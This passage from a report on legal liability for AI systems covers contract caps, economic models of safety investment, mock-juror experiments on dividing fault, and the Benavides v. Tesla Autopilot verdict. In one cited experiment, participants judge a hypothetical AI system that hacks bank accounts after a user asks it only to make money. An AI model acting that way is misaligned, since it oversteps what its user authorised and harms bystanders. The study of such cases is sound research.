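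The cap applies when the deployer itself wants compensation from the developer. Suppose the deployer pays $3.0 million a year for the model and an accident costs it $100 million. The deployer could recover only $3.0 million, even if the contract allowed claims for lost data. At a 2.5% yearly chance of an accident, a careless developer would expect to pay the deployer $75,000 a year, far less than the $1.0 million that training costs. Training lowers the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points. For damages alone to justify it, the cap would have to exceed $50 million if the developer must pay for every accident, or $40 million if it pays only when it has been careless. These thresholds are the same as for a developer short of assets.

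Both companies also make their customers responsible for checking the AI's work. Anthropic requires businesses to judge whether outputs suit their purpose, including whether a person should review them. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for what its agents do on their behalf and for supervising the agents in proportion to the possible consequences. These clauses do not bind bystanders, but a developer can cite them in court as evidence that the deployer or user was at fault. Consumers who are harmed face a tighter limit. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks terms of service, Anthropic's consumer terms limit a user's damages to the greater of $100 or 12 months' payments.

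Providers may be more willing to cover copyright claims because they chose the training data, whereas deployers decide which databases an agent can reach. OpenAI's copyright indemnity does not apply if the customer disabled or ignored its filters, or should have known that the output was infringing, so customers still have reason to be careful. An indemnity for deleted data could have a similar condition, such as requiring a working confirmation screen.

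Some laws restrict contract clauses that shift or limit liability. Colorado voids certain indemnities in discrimination cases, and the AI LEAD Act would ban unreasonable limits on liability between developers and deployers. Where no such restriction applies, a developer's spending on safety depends heavily on whether deployers will pay more for a safer model.

### A provider and several competing firms

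*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market with one model provider and at least two competing firms. The firms might be travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot saves them money but sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancellations, which leads to fines or hurts their reputation. At first, only the firms bear these losses.

The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with the provider over its access fee, adds safety training of its own if it wants to, and decides how much to sell. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

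a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here *n* is the amount of training data the provider collects and *k* is the amount the firm adds. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general-purpose data helps each firm less than the firm's own data. The term *a* covers ordinary production costs and accidents that no training would prevent. The rest is the cost of accidents that training can reduce, and β determines how quickly that cost falls.

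Each firm trains enough to bring the total, k + n^ρ, up to its target. If the provider trains more, the firms reduce their effective training by the same amount until they do none.

The provider's training serves every firm at once, but the provider receives only part of the value it creates. It pays for the training before fees are negotiated, and each firm then agrees to pay only a fraction φ of its gain, where φ is the provider's bargaining power. While the firms still do some training, a provider that charges subscription fees collects φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times as much data as would maximize the industry's profits, or a quarter as much if φ and ρ are both one half. Usage fees make the shortfall worse, because a higher fee also makes firms sell less. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to do more, but each negotiates separately.

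This shortfall does not always make the product less safe, because the firms make up the difference. They may reach the same level of safety at a higher cost, with ten travel agencies each paying for training that the provider could have done once. The product is less safe only if a fully rewarded provider would have exceeded the firms' own target.

Competition pushes the firms in the other direction. A firm with fewer costly accidents can undercut its rivals, and part of its gain is business they lose. With ten firms, products that are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, each firm aims for twice as much training as would maximize their joint profits. That is too much only from the industry's point of view, because joint profits leave out harm to customers and bystanders that no firm pays for. Counting harm to customers can raise or lower the best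 level of training. It can lower it because safer chatbots are cheaper to run, so firms sell more and cause more of the accidents that training cannot prevent.

Tsoy then adds minimum standards. A standard for the finished product changes nothing if the firms already meet it. If it is stricter, the firms train up to the required level, and the provider trains at least as much as before. A standard for the provider's model makes the provider train more, but the firms cut back, so the product becomes safer only once the standard exceeds the firms' target. A moderate standard for the model can still save money by moving training to the provider. One that is too strict may lead firms to give up the AI system or the provider to leave the market. These results assume perfect enforcement, which is a strong assumption for a standard that inspectors would have to verify from training records.

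### Making the provider liable

In an appendix, Tsoy makes the provider liable for accidents at the firms as well. The provider then cares how much training each firm does, so it and each firm bargain over training as well as the fee. The firms' target depends on the cost of preventable accidents multiplied by the margin between the highest price any buyer would pay and the unavoidable cost of production.

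New liability raises the first number, which pushes the companies toward more safety training. It also reduces the margin, because the provider has to pay for some accidents that no training would prevent. Sales fall, and a company that sells less gains less from making each sale safer. The table illustrates this with invented figures, setting both the highest price and β to 1.

| Liability | Margin | Preventable accident cost | Product | Training target |
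|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms only | 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.0120 | 100 |
| New provider liability, few unpreventable accidents | 0.57 | 0.030 | 0.0171 | 119 |
| New provider liability, many unpreventable accidents | 0.35 | 0.030 | 0.0105 | 94 |
| Half the firms' liability moved to the provider | 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.0120 | 100 |

In this example, the net effect is less training only if unpreventable accidents cost more than a third of the margin. That might happen with a medical chatbot that advises very sick people, but it seems unlikely for most software.

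The last row is the most important for rules that divide fault. If a court only moves existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider adds the cost to the access fee, and nobody's safety spending or profit changes. A developer with a 33% share of the fault would then train its model just as much as one with a 67% share, and the dilution that shared fault causes in the database example would disappear. Liability increases safety here only if it raises the total the companies pay, for example by making them compensate bystanders who previously recovered nothing.

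Even then, the provider may not do the extra work itself. As long as the firms still do some training, Tsoy's formula for the provider's own investment does not depend on the cost of accidents, so the whole increase comes from the firms.

Tsoy's model covers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, and leaves out catastrophic harm. Access fees would poorly reflect the risk of such harm, because a travel agency that would go bankrupt either way has no reason to pay the provider more to reduce the chance of a $100 billion disaster.

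### Who should answer for false outputs

In Tsoy's model, the firms know how much safety training the provider has done when they negotiate the fee. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026, revised from a 2025 working paper) assume that they don't. In their model, an expert, such as a doctor, uses an AI system to make a decision that could harm someone else. They call the expert the operator, who is both deployer and user in this report's terms.

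In a version with their numbers, a surgeon is deciding whether to operate. Operating is worth 4 to her, but in 30% of cases it would harm the patient by 20 and her reputation by 4. She can ask an AI system for a recommendation. Some of its answers are reliable and always right, and the others are hallucinations, which are right half the time. A system that gives reliable answers 40% of the time is therefore right 70% of the time. Checking an answer costs the surgeon 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations.

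If the surgeon is liable, she bears all the harm, so she checks whenever checking is worth its cost. With these numbers, she ignores a system that is less than 14% reliable, checks its favorable answers if it is between 14% and 89% reliable, and trusts it without checking if it is more reliable than that. But the developer then spends nothing on reliability, because it owes no damages and the surgeon, who cannot see its investment, won't pay more for the system.

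If the developer is liable, it improves the system until the next improvement would cost more than it saves in damages. But the surgeon then has only her reputation to lose, which is not enough here to make her check. The table shows the outcome at three levels of technology. The baseline is the reliability the developer gets for free from earlier research. The gain is what the surgeon and the developer get from using the system, minus the harm to patients, which one or the other always pays for.

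| Baseline reliability | Surgeon liable: reliability | Surgeon checks? | Gain | Developer liable: reliability | Surgeon checks? | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | Yes | 0.81 | 55% | No | 0.60 |
| 80% | 80% | Yes | 2.04 | 89% | No | 2.19 |
| 90% | 90% | No | 2.36 | 98% | No | 2.60 |

Making the surgeon liable is better at a baseline of 40% because her checks prevent more harm than the developer's investment would. At 90%, she would not check even if she were liable, so making her liable only removes the developer's reason to improve the system. The better rule switches from surgeon liability to developer liability at about 65%. De Chiara and colleagues prove more generally that operator liability can be better only if it leads operators to check, and that developer liability is always better once the technology is good enough.

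The paper also covers splitting liability between the developer and the surgeon. Each side's incentive then depends on its share, and the result can be worse than making either one fully liable. Suppose baseline reliability is 80% and the developer pays 33% of the harm. The developer then makes only a third of the improvement it would make if fully liable, raising reliability to 83%, and the surgeon, who pays the other 67%, no longer finds it worthwhile to check. The gain is 2.04, about the same as if the surgeon were fully liable and less than if the developer were.

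Another option is to make the surgeon liable unless she checked, which is close to a negligence rule for operators. She then checks more than is efficient, because checking also lets her escape liability. The rule also requires her to prove in court that she checked, and the developer stops investing once the system is good enough that she stops checking. Still, it often combines careful operators with a developer that risks liability, and simple operator liability is better in few cases.

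If operators catch more hallucinations, a liable developer expects to pay less in damages and may invest too little in safety. A hospital that trains its doctors to spot false outputs could therefore end up with a less reliable system.

These results depend on the developer's investment being hidden. If buyers could see it, operator liability alone would lead to the efficient result, because the surgeon would pay more for a more reliable system. De Chiara and colleagues note that a provider's promise to cover its customers' losses might help when buyers cannot see the investment. Their example is Microsoft's 2023 announcement that it would protect paying customers against copyright suits over its AI's output. The promise gives Microsoft its own reason to avoid infringement, so customers can rely on it without inspecting the model.

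### A weak rule that makes the product less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that a minimum safety standard can make a product less safe. In their model, the developer of a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it first agree on how to split the revenue. The developer then sets the system's initial level of safety, and the specialist raises it. Safer systems earn more, but each extra improvement costs more than the last.

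The paper's simplest example starts with no regulation, and the final safety level is 0.50. A regulator then requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach 0.49. The table shows what happens if the two companies split the revenue equally, and how standards for both companies change the result.

| Rule | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
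| No standard | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a standard, the specialist would add only 0.25 no matter how little the developer had done, so the developer has to contribute if it wants a safe product to sell. With the standard, the developer can do nothing and rely on the specialist to reach 0.49, because the specialist would rather comply and earn a little than leave the market. The developer loses almost no revenue and saves its entire investment. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard for the specialist alone has this effect for any split of the revenue that gives both a share.

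Standards for both companies can have the opposite effect. In the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more. The companies could not have reached this result by agreement alone, because each would have gained by doing less than it had promised. A legal requirement makes the promises credible, which may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

The same thing could happen under negligence law if courts often found deployers careless for selling an unsafe product but rarely examined what the developer had done. A developer that expected its deployers to meet the courts' standard on their own could leave the safety work to them. The danger is greatest if that standard is slightly below what the two companies would have achieved without it.

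### Why the models disagree

Tsoy finds no backfiring effect and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model, which simplifies costs and does not represent competition and bargaining in detail. When the companies bargain seems especially important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on how to split the revenue before the developer invests, so a developer that cuts its safety work keeps the same percentage. In Tsoy's model, the provider and the firms negotiate after the provider invests, so a provider that leaves more work to the firms receives a lower fee.

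OpenAI's 2025 agreement lets it change prices on 14 days' notice, and Anthropic can change its published rates on 30 days' notice, so prices can follow changes in a model's safety. But OpenAI's larger customers may also commit to a minimum payment that they cannot cancel. A deployer that has made this commitment has already agreed on the price, so the provider loses less if it neglects safety afterward.

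Tsoy disagrees with De Chiara and colleagues about whether developer liability matters because they make different assumptions about what buyers know. Each assumption suits different accidents. A travel agency can ask a chatbot a thousand questions about cancellations and count the wrong answers, so it can pay for accuracy, as Tsoy assumes. The deployer in the database example cannot easily learn whether its yearly risk is 0.5% or 2.5%, since even at the higher figure it would wait 40 years on average for an accident. A developer with thousands of deployers would learn the risk much sooner. For rare and serious failures, the model with hidden investment is more realistic, and in that model the division of liability affects how much the developer spends.

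The models also differ in how they treat victims. De Chiara and colleagues assume that victims receive full compensation from someone who can afford it, and say that the best rule would change if either party were judgment-proof. Laufer and colleagues' model has no victims, only buyers who pay more for safety. Tsoy's firms pay fines and lose reputation, but bystanders have no claim in the basic model. The case in which only the fees change therefore fits a dispute between two solvent companies much better than an accident that injures a stranger.

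## How jurors arrive at the percentages

When an accident injures a stranger and the case goes to trial, how much the developer pays depends on the percentage of fault that jurors assign to it. The judge tells them what counts as negligence, but gives them no method for deciding whether a careless company deserves 20% of the fault or 40%. In the database example with a careless deployer, the developer buys its $1.0 million training if it expects 33% of the fault, but not if it expects 20%. Jurors' habits in assigning blame can therefore determine whether spending on safety saves the developer money.

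### Blame for a machine that cannot pay

Nguyen and colleagues studied these habits in a preregistered experiment, meaning they recorded their predictions before collecting data. They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant judged two of four invented accidents as a juror, with each accident costing the victim $100,000.

One story was about the server accident. In another, a fan cloned an influencer's voice and posted recordings in which she seemed to have been kidnapped and to be crying for help. A scammer played one of the recordings to her husband, who sent the money without calling her. In the weight-loss story, a man with a kidney condition ignored an AI system's advice to see a doctor and tried a fast that a friend had suggested. In the last story, an editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system,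 which later reproduced long passages for strangers.

The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that built and ran the AI system, and the system. Of the 190 who passed the comprehension checks for both accidents, 69 (36%) gave the system some fault at least once. Jurors did so in nearly 40% of answers about the server and the novel, where the company had contributed to the harm, but in 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan, where the company had not.

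One juror gave the AI system 65% of the fault for the deleted files and the company none, because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the system 35% but noted that it could delete files only because the company's settings allowed it. Jurors who thought the AI systems they use every day were more like minds were hardly more inclined to blame one. A lawyer trying to exclude jurors who would blame the AI would therefore learn little by asking whether they think chatbots have feelings.

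The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault among the other three parties. Three jurors who had given identical answers about the novel now disagreed.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A afterward | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B afterward | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
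| Juror C afterward | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Nguyen and colleagues say that blame "leaks" when it moves from the AI system to the victim or the user, and they measure this in two ways. Under the absolute measure, the company should take over the system's whole 15%, as it did in Juror A's answer, so 8 points leaked in Juror B's answer. Under the proportional measure, the other shares should keep their old ratio. The company had 40 of the remaining 85 points, or 47%, which is what Juror B gave it, so nothing leaked. Juror C's answer leaked blame by both measures.

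Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system, 71 (73%) leaked by the absolute measure. The blame went to the user alone in 31 of those 71, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, 26 of 95 answers (27%) leaked. This excludes two answers that had given the system all the fault and so had no ratio to preserve.

The absolute measure is right if the law treats an AI system as its company's employee or product. If the system is more like a wrongdoer who cannot pay, the proportional measure fits better because it uses the same method as reallocation. Both percentages apply only to jurors who blamed the machine. Among all 389 valid answers, 18% leaked by the absolute measure and 7% by the proportional one.

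Leakage is therefore uncommon, but it can cost victims a lot of money and save companies a lot. Juror C cut the company's share from 40% to 30%. If the developer's share in the database example fell by the same ten points, from 33% to 23%, the developer would expect to pay only $0.8 million a year for skipping training that costs $1.0 million.

The experiment also tested how consistently jurors turn conduct into percentages. Psychologists led by Bertram Malle had proposed that blame for an unintended harm depends on whether someone caused it, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. When a juror thought more of these conditions applied to one party than to another, the juror gave that party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if the same shares had been shuffled at random. But when a juror judged two parties alike on every condition, their shares were within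 ten points of each other only 37% of the time, against 27% by chance. The jurors were much better at ranking the parties than at deciding how far apart they were, but several liability makes each company pay in proportion to its share.

### Whether people blame the person or the machine

Other experiments have tested whether people blame machines less than humans. Awad, Levine and co-authors (2020) described crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup driver whose job was to correct mistakes, and they varied which of the two was a machine. When only one driver had erred, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine, but when both had erred, they blamed the machine less than the human.

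Participants blamed a machine driver less when its backup was a human. They rated the machine's blame at 68 out of 100 when another machine failed to correct it and at 57 when a human failed to, although the main driver had done exactly the same thing in both cases.

Awad and Levine expect juries to excuse carmakers for the same reason, and suggest federal safety rules to make up for it. But the size of the effect varied a great deal. Humans scored about 17 points higher than machines in the first two experiments and 11 points higher when the stories looked like newspaper articles. In a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the group most like a jury pool, the gap was under 3 points. The verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla*, which put two-thirds of the fault on the driver, is in the direction they predicted, but one verdict is weak evidence for a bias of that size.

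People can also blame an AI system more than its user. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the system's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. When the user had ordered the hacking, they rated the system's blame at 47 and the user's at 87.

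The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look, because in both, people blamed a human heavily when they had broken a clear duty. The backup driver had a duty to watch the road and failed, while the user who asked for money had done nothing obviously wrong. A user who gives an agent a harmless instruction, like the restaurant owner who wanted his website fixed, should therefore get less blame than an inattentive driver.

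Participants scored each party separately and the scores did not have to add up to 100, so these ratings are not verdicts. A jury would have to assign the AI system's 78 points to a person or company. Carro and Lagnado found that when a story included the system's developer, participants saw the developer as an important cause and the user as a lesser one. Their samples were small, about 50 people per story, but the finding gives a user's lawyer a reason to bring the developer into the case and the developer a reason to stay out.

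Some of the pressure to blame human operators comes from outside the courtroom. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when a complex system fails, the nearest human takes the blame and this protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside during a crash. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers attributed the accident to human error. But the control room had no gauge that directly showed the level of cooling water, and managers had left a recurring blockage unrepaired for weeks.

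Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they cannot show how often it occurs, but they do suggest how a company could exploit it. A deployer might pay an employee to approve an agent's deletions faster than anyone could read them. The employee's approvals would prevent few accidents but give a jury someone else to blame.

Jurors do not always hold the human responsible for relying on a machine. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults to act as jurors in a suit by a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor had been on a scale from 1 to 7.

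| AI system's advice | Doctor accepted it | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| Unusual dose | 5.16 | 5.03 |

The doctor who rejected standard advice received the worst rating. The ratings for accepting and rejecting unusual advice were statistically equivalent, so a doctor who followed the AI away from normal practice was rated no worse for it. These results match those of an earlier American experiment with 2,000 adults, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021).

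If jurors excuse doctors who follow the machine, more of the loss should fall on the developer or stay with the patient. The experiment did not test which, because the doctor was the only defendant. The results also suggest that doctors have less to fear from not checking the machine's advice than the surgeon does in De Chiara and colleagues' model.

### What jurors do near a cutoff

In many states, a single percentage point of fault can have large consequences, so jurors might adjust their findings to avoid a result they dislike. In the last stage of their experiment, Nguyen and colleagues taught a third of their jurors only pure comparative negligence and several liability. Each of the others also learned one all-or-nothing rule: contributory negligence, a 50% bar, joint and several liability, or joint and several liability with a 51% threshold. The jurors then divided the fault again,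 while a calculator showed how much money each answer would give the victim.

The researchers predicted that jurors would move their percentages across the cutoff to help the victim, but few did. Among jurors who had learned an all-or-nothing rule, 10 of 258 answers crossed the cutoff, nine of them in the victim's favor. In the comparison group, 3 of 131 did. No rule had a statistically significant effect by itself. With all four combined, the rules made an answer 3.9 percentage points more likely to end on the side that favored the victim, with a confidence interval of 0.3 to 7.6 points.

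The few jurors who moved a share of fault across a cutoff and explained why gave factual reasons and did not mention the rule. One raised the company's share for the leaked novel from 10% to 51%, assuming the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe, though nothing in the story suggested this. Another lowered the store owner's share in the server accident from 50% to 49% and called it a small adjustment. An appeals court could not tell from such explanations that the rule had influenced the verdict.

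The design may have made the effect look smaller than it is. The researchers reminded jurors of their earlier answers, which probably encouraged jurors to repeat them. Many jurors' first answers were also too far from the cutoff for a small change to matter. In the contributory negligence group, fewer than a quarter of the first answers gave the victim between 1% and 20% of the fault, the range in which the researchers expected jurors to be tempted to change their answers.

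The effect is larger in real verdicts. *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes* (Best and Donohue, 2012) compared 823 jury findings from 2001 and 2005, 388 from states with pure comparative negligence and 435 from states with a 51% bar.

| Victim's share of fault | Verdicts under the pure rule | Verdicts under a 51% bar |
|---|---|---|
| 0–39% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| 40–49% | 12.1% | 19.5% |
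| Exactly 50% | 16.0% | 20.9% |
| 51–100% | 21.9% | 7.6% |

Researchers found that juries in states with a bar were 21.5 percentage points less likely to assign the victim more than 50% of the fault, after adjusting for the type of case, the parties and the state's population. Most of these juries knew the effect of their percentages, because only one of the 13 states with a bar in the sample, Wisconsin, requires judges to keep it from the jury.

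Some of the gap reflects who sues, because a victim who was plainly 80% at fault has no reason to go to court in a state with a bar. Best and Donohue argue that this cannot explain the extra verdicts at or just below 50%, since lawyers cannot predict a jury's percentages that precisely. They are only partly right, because having fewer verdicts above 50% automatically makes every other group a larger share of the total. When verdicts above 50% are excluded, the share at exactly 50% is almost the same under both rules (20% and 23%), but the share between 40% and 49% is still higher under the bar (21% against 15%). Jurors probably do lower some victims' percentages to below the cutoff, but less often than the raw figures suggest.

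Nguyen and colleagues note that comparing states cannot prove that the bar caused the difference. But real jurors also see the injured person, hear the lawyers argue over the percentages and talk to one another, so the effect could plausibly be stronger in court.

When juries lower a victim's share of the fault to avoid the bar, the developer pays more than it would under the pure rule. If juries think the careless customers in the database example deserve 60% of the fault and say so, a developer that skips its training expects to pay $1.2 million a year under the pure rule and nothing under a 51% bar. If they write 50% to avoid the bar, it pays $1.5 million. Best and Donohue found no significant difference in damages between the two groups of states, and suggest that the businesses and insurers who favor the bar might do better without it. Jurors may also offset their generosity by reducing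 damages. In an earlier experiment that Best and Donohue describe, mock jurors who knew about the bar gave victims less of the fault but also awarded smaller damages, so the total was about the same.

### A special rule for careless deployers and users

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislatures should apply joint and several liability, even in states that have abandoned it, when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use a generative AI system and together cause a single unintended harm. This would protect victims when jurors shift blame to a user without money. Nevada and Oregon, which generally use several liability, already make a similar exception for hazardous waste and some other pollution.

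A common objection to joint and several liability is that jurors will invent some fault for an innocent company so that the victim can collect. In the experiment, jurors had assigned the company no fault in 58 answers before they learned this rule, and they assigned it some fault in only two of those answers afterward. This is some evidence against the objection, but the researchers did not tell jurors whether anyone could pay. In a real trial, jurors could guess that a large AI company is better able to pay than a restaurant owner.

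The proposal would have no effect when blame moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers. It could also be a burden on small companies, though Nguyen and colleagues think stronger incentives for safety would justify that.

The experiment's limits matter more for developers than for deployers. All the participants had a bachelor's degree and answered alone online, without lawyers, witnesses or deliberation. Deliberation may cancel out some extreme answers, but it will not remove a bias that most jurors share. The study also treated the developer and the deployer as one company, on the reasoning that two corporations can divide the cost by contract, so it offers no evidence about how jurors would split fault between them. As worded, the proposal covers parties that deployed or used the system, so a developer that only sold its model to the deployer might fall outside it.

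### What mistakes in court do to the safety budget

Random disagreement between juries harms incentives less than one might expect. If half of all juries would assign the developer 13% of the fault and half would assign it 53%, its expected share under several liability is 33%, so it makes the same decision about training as it would if every jury assigned it 33%.

A cutoff changes this. Suppose half of all juries would give the careless customers 35% of the fault and half would give them 55%. Under pure comparative negligence, a developer that skips the training can expect to pay $1.65 million a year. Under a 51% bar, it owes nothing in half the cases, and its expected payment falls to $0.975 million, slightly less than the cost of the training. If juries in the second group lowered the customers' share to 50%, as the verdicts from 2001 and 2005 suggest some would, the expected payment would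 rise to about $1.73 million and the developer would buy the training.

Mistakes about whether a company was careless at all are more harmful. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, showed that such mistakes have two opposite effects. A careless company may escape liability, so it saves less by being careful. But if extra care lowers the chance of being held liable, the company may take more care than is worthwhile. Calfee and Craswell returned to the subject in a journal article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

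Write *F* for the chance that a company has to pay for an accident and *D* for the yearly expected harm. At the efficient level of care, another dollar of care prevents one dollar of harm. It saves the company

*F* + (the fall in *F*) × *D*

and the company takes too little care if this is less than a dollar and too much if it is more. For example, let *F* be 30% and *D* $0.5 million. Another $10,000 of care prevents $10,000 of harm, which saves the company $3,000. If it also lowers *F* by one percentage point, the company saves about $5,000 more. The total of $8,000 is less than the cost, so the company stops too early. If it lowers *F* by two points, the company saves about $13,000 and keeps spending beyond the efficient level.

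The result therefore depends on whether jurors can recognize care. They can easily see that an agent had a confirmation screen, but few could tell a well-trained model from a badly trained one. Extra training may hardly change the chance of liability, in which case the effect that weakens care would dominate.

Suppose that in the database example the deployer is careless and the developer's share is 33% whenever a court finds the developer at fault. The expected harm is $3.5 million a year without the training and $1.5 million with it.

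| Court's mistakes | Developer pays without training | Developer pays with training | Saved by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.155m | $0 | $1.155m |
| Misses carelessness 10% of the time | $1.04m | $0 | $1.04m |
| Blames a careful developer 20% of the time | $1.155m | $0.10m | $1.06m |
| Both | $1.04m | $0.10m | $0.94m |

Either mistake alone leaves the $1.0 million training worth buying. Together they make it a poor investment, although it still prevents $2.0 million of harm. In symbols, the developer buys the training if

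*s* × (*d* × p₀ − *w* × p₁) × h > c

where *d* is the chance that a court catches a careless developer and *w* is the chance that it wrongly blames a careful one. With *d* at 90% and *w* at 20%, the break-even share *s* rises from about 29% to 35%.

The same mistakes would not have mattered if the deployer had been careful, because a developer that skipped the training would have been the only careless party. Training would have saved it $2.15 million a year. Errors in court do the most harm when other parties already share the blame. If the deployer has no money, joint and several liability would also restore the developer's incentive to pay for the training. The developer would expect to pay $3.15 million without the training and $0.3 million with it, though in the second case it would have done nothing wrong.

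Narrower damages make the problem worse. Calfee and Craswell found that if a careless company pays only for the harm its carelessness added, uncertainty always leads to too little care. Kahan's rule on causation would have this effect here. At a 33% share, the developer would save only about $0.6 million a year by training its model.

The usual remedy is to multiply damages by one over the chance of being held liable, so a company held liable 90% of the time pays about 11% extra. Calfee and Craswell showed that this multiplier is correct only under the narrower damages. Where careless companies pay for all the harm, the right multiplier is smaller, and sometimes less than one, because the fear of liability already encourages extra care. In the example with both mistakes, raising awards by about 7% would be enough to make the developer train its model. A judge would need to know both error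 rates to calculate that figure, and the experiments on blame don't measure either one.

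## A decided case: Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the fault for a crash that killed one bystander and badly injured another. It was the first federal jury verdict over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla built the system and sold it in its own car, so it was both developer and deployer, and the driver was the user.

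### The crash and the claims

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his 2019 Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with the plaintiffs before the trial, leaving Tesla as the only defendant, but the jury still had to decide McGee's share of the fault.

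The case went to the jury only on strict product liability, according to an appeal brief by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group. The victims' side therefore did not have to prove that Tesla had been careless. It had to prove that the car's design was defective or its warnings inadequate, and that this had caused the crash. It made three complaints about the design:

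- Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for, such as this one, which had cross traffic.
- It checked whether the driver's hands were on the wheel but not whether he was watching the road. McGee had set off its warnings before, and it had temporarily locked him out.
- The car neither warned him about the parked Tahoe nor braked for it.

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) blamed McGee alone and argued that carmakers are not responsible for all harm caused by reckless drivers. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he would have stopped if he had been watching. Tesla also argued that rival cars were no safer. More than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019, but only one, a Cadillac, restricted it to mapped roads, and only four used cameras to watch the driver. Tesla said that no car on sale would have stopped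 in time.

The comparison with rivals matters legally because Florida law tells jurors to consider the state of the art when the maker built the product. It is less useful for judging whether a precaution was worth its cost. The Cadillac showed that a maker could limit the roads on which its system worked, though Tesla replied that Cadillac's system was different because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

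Tesla's argument about causation was stronger. McGee drove the road every week and knew about the stop sign. Without Autopilot to steer for him, he might have kept his eyes on the road, or he might have reached for the phone anyway. Judge Beth Bloom left most of these questions to the jury in a 70-page pretrial ruling, which Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* describes. If she had treated McGee's recklessness as the sole legal cause, Tesla would have owed nothing.

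### What the percentages meant in dollars

The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, so under several liability Tesla owed a third of the victims' losses. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports the parents' combined award, and the other figures come from Tesla's motion.

| | Loss found by the jury | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's parents | $59.0m | $19.5m |
| Angulo | $70.0m | $23.1m |
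| All compensatory damages | $129.0m | $42.6m |
| Punitive damages | | $200.0m |
| Total | | $242.6m |

McGee's 67% came to $86.4 million, far more than most drivers could pay. Under joint and several liability, the victims could have collected that share from Tesla as well. The jury awarded the $200 million against Tesla alone, so the judge did not reduce it for McGee's fault.

If McGee had been the person injured, he could have collected a third of his losses under the same division of fault, because Florida still used pure comparative negligence in 2019. Under the general fault rules of about 40 states, he would have collected nothing, because his share was more than half. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves.

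### What a third of the loss would have bought

We can use the jury's damages to estimate how much a company would spend on safety if it had to pay 33% of them. The costs and effects of the precautions below are invented.

Suppose that limiting Autopilot to suitable roads would cost Tesla $60 million a year, mostly in lost sales, and would prevent one crash like this each year. Stronger attention checks would cost $15 million a year and prevent one such crash every two years. Both are worth having, because the road limits would prevent $129 million of harm a year and the attention checks $64.5 million.

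If Tesla always paid 33% of the loss and no punitive damages, it would add the attention checks because they would save it $21.3 million a year, more than they cost. It would not add the road limits, which would save it $42.6 million, less than they cost.

This assumes that Tesla would still owe 33% for crashes that happened despite the road limits. If the limits would convince juries that the car was not defective, Tesla would also stop paying for those crashes. With one such crash a year, the limits would save Tesla $85.1 million and be worth adopting. Negligence had the same advantage over strict liability when a developer shared the fault.

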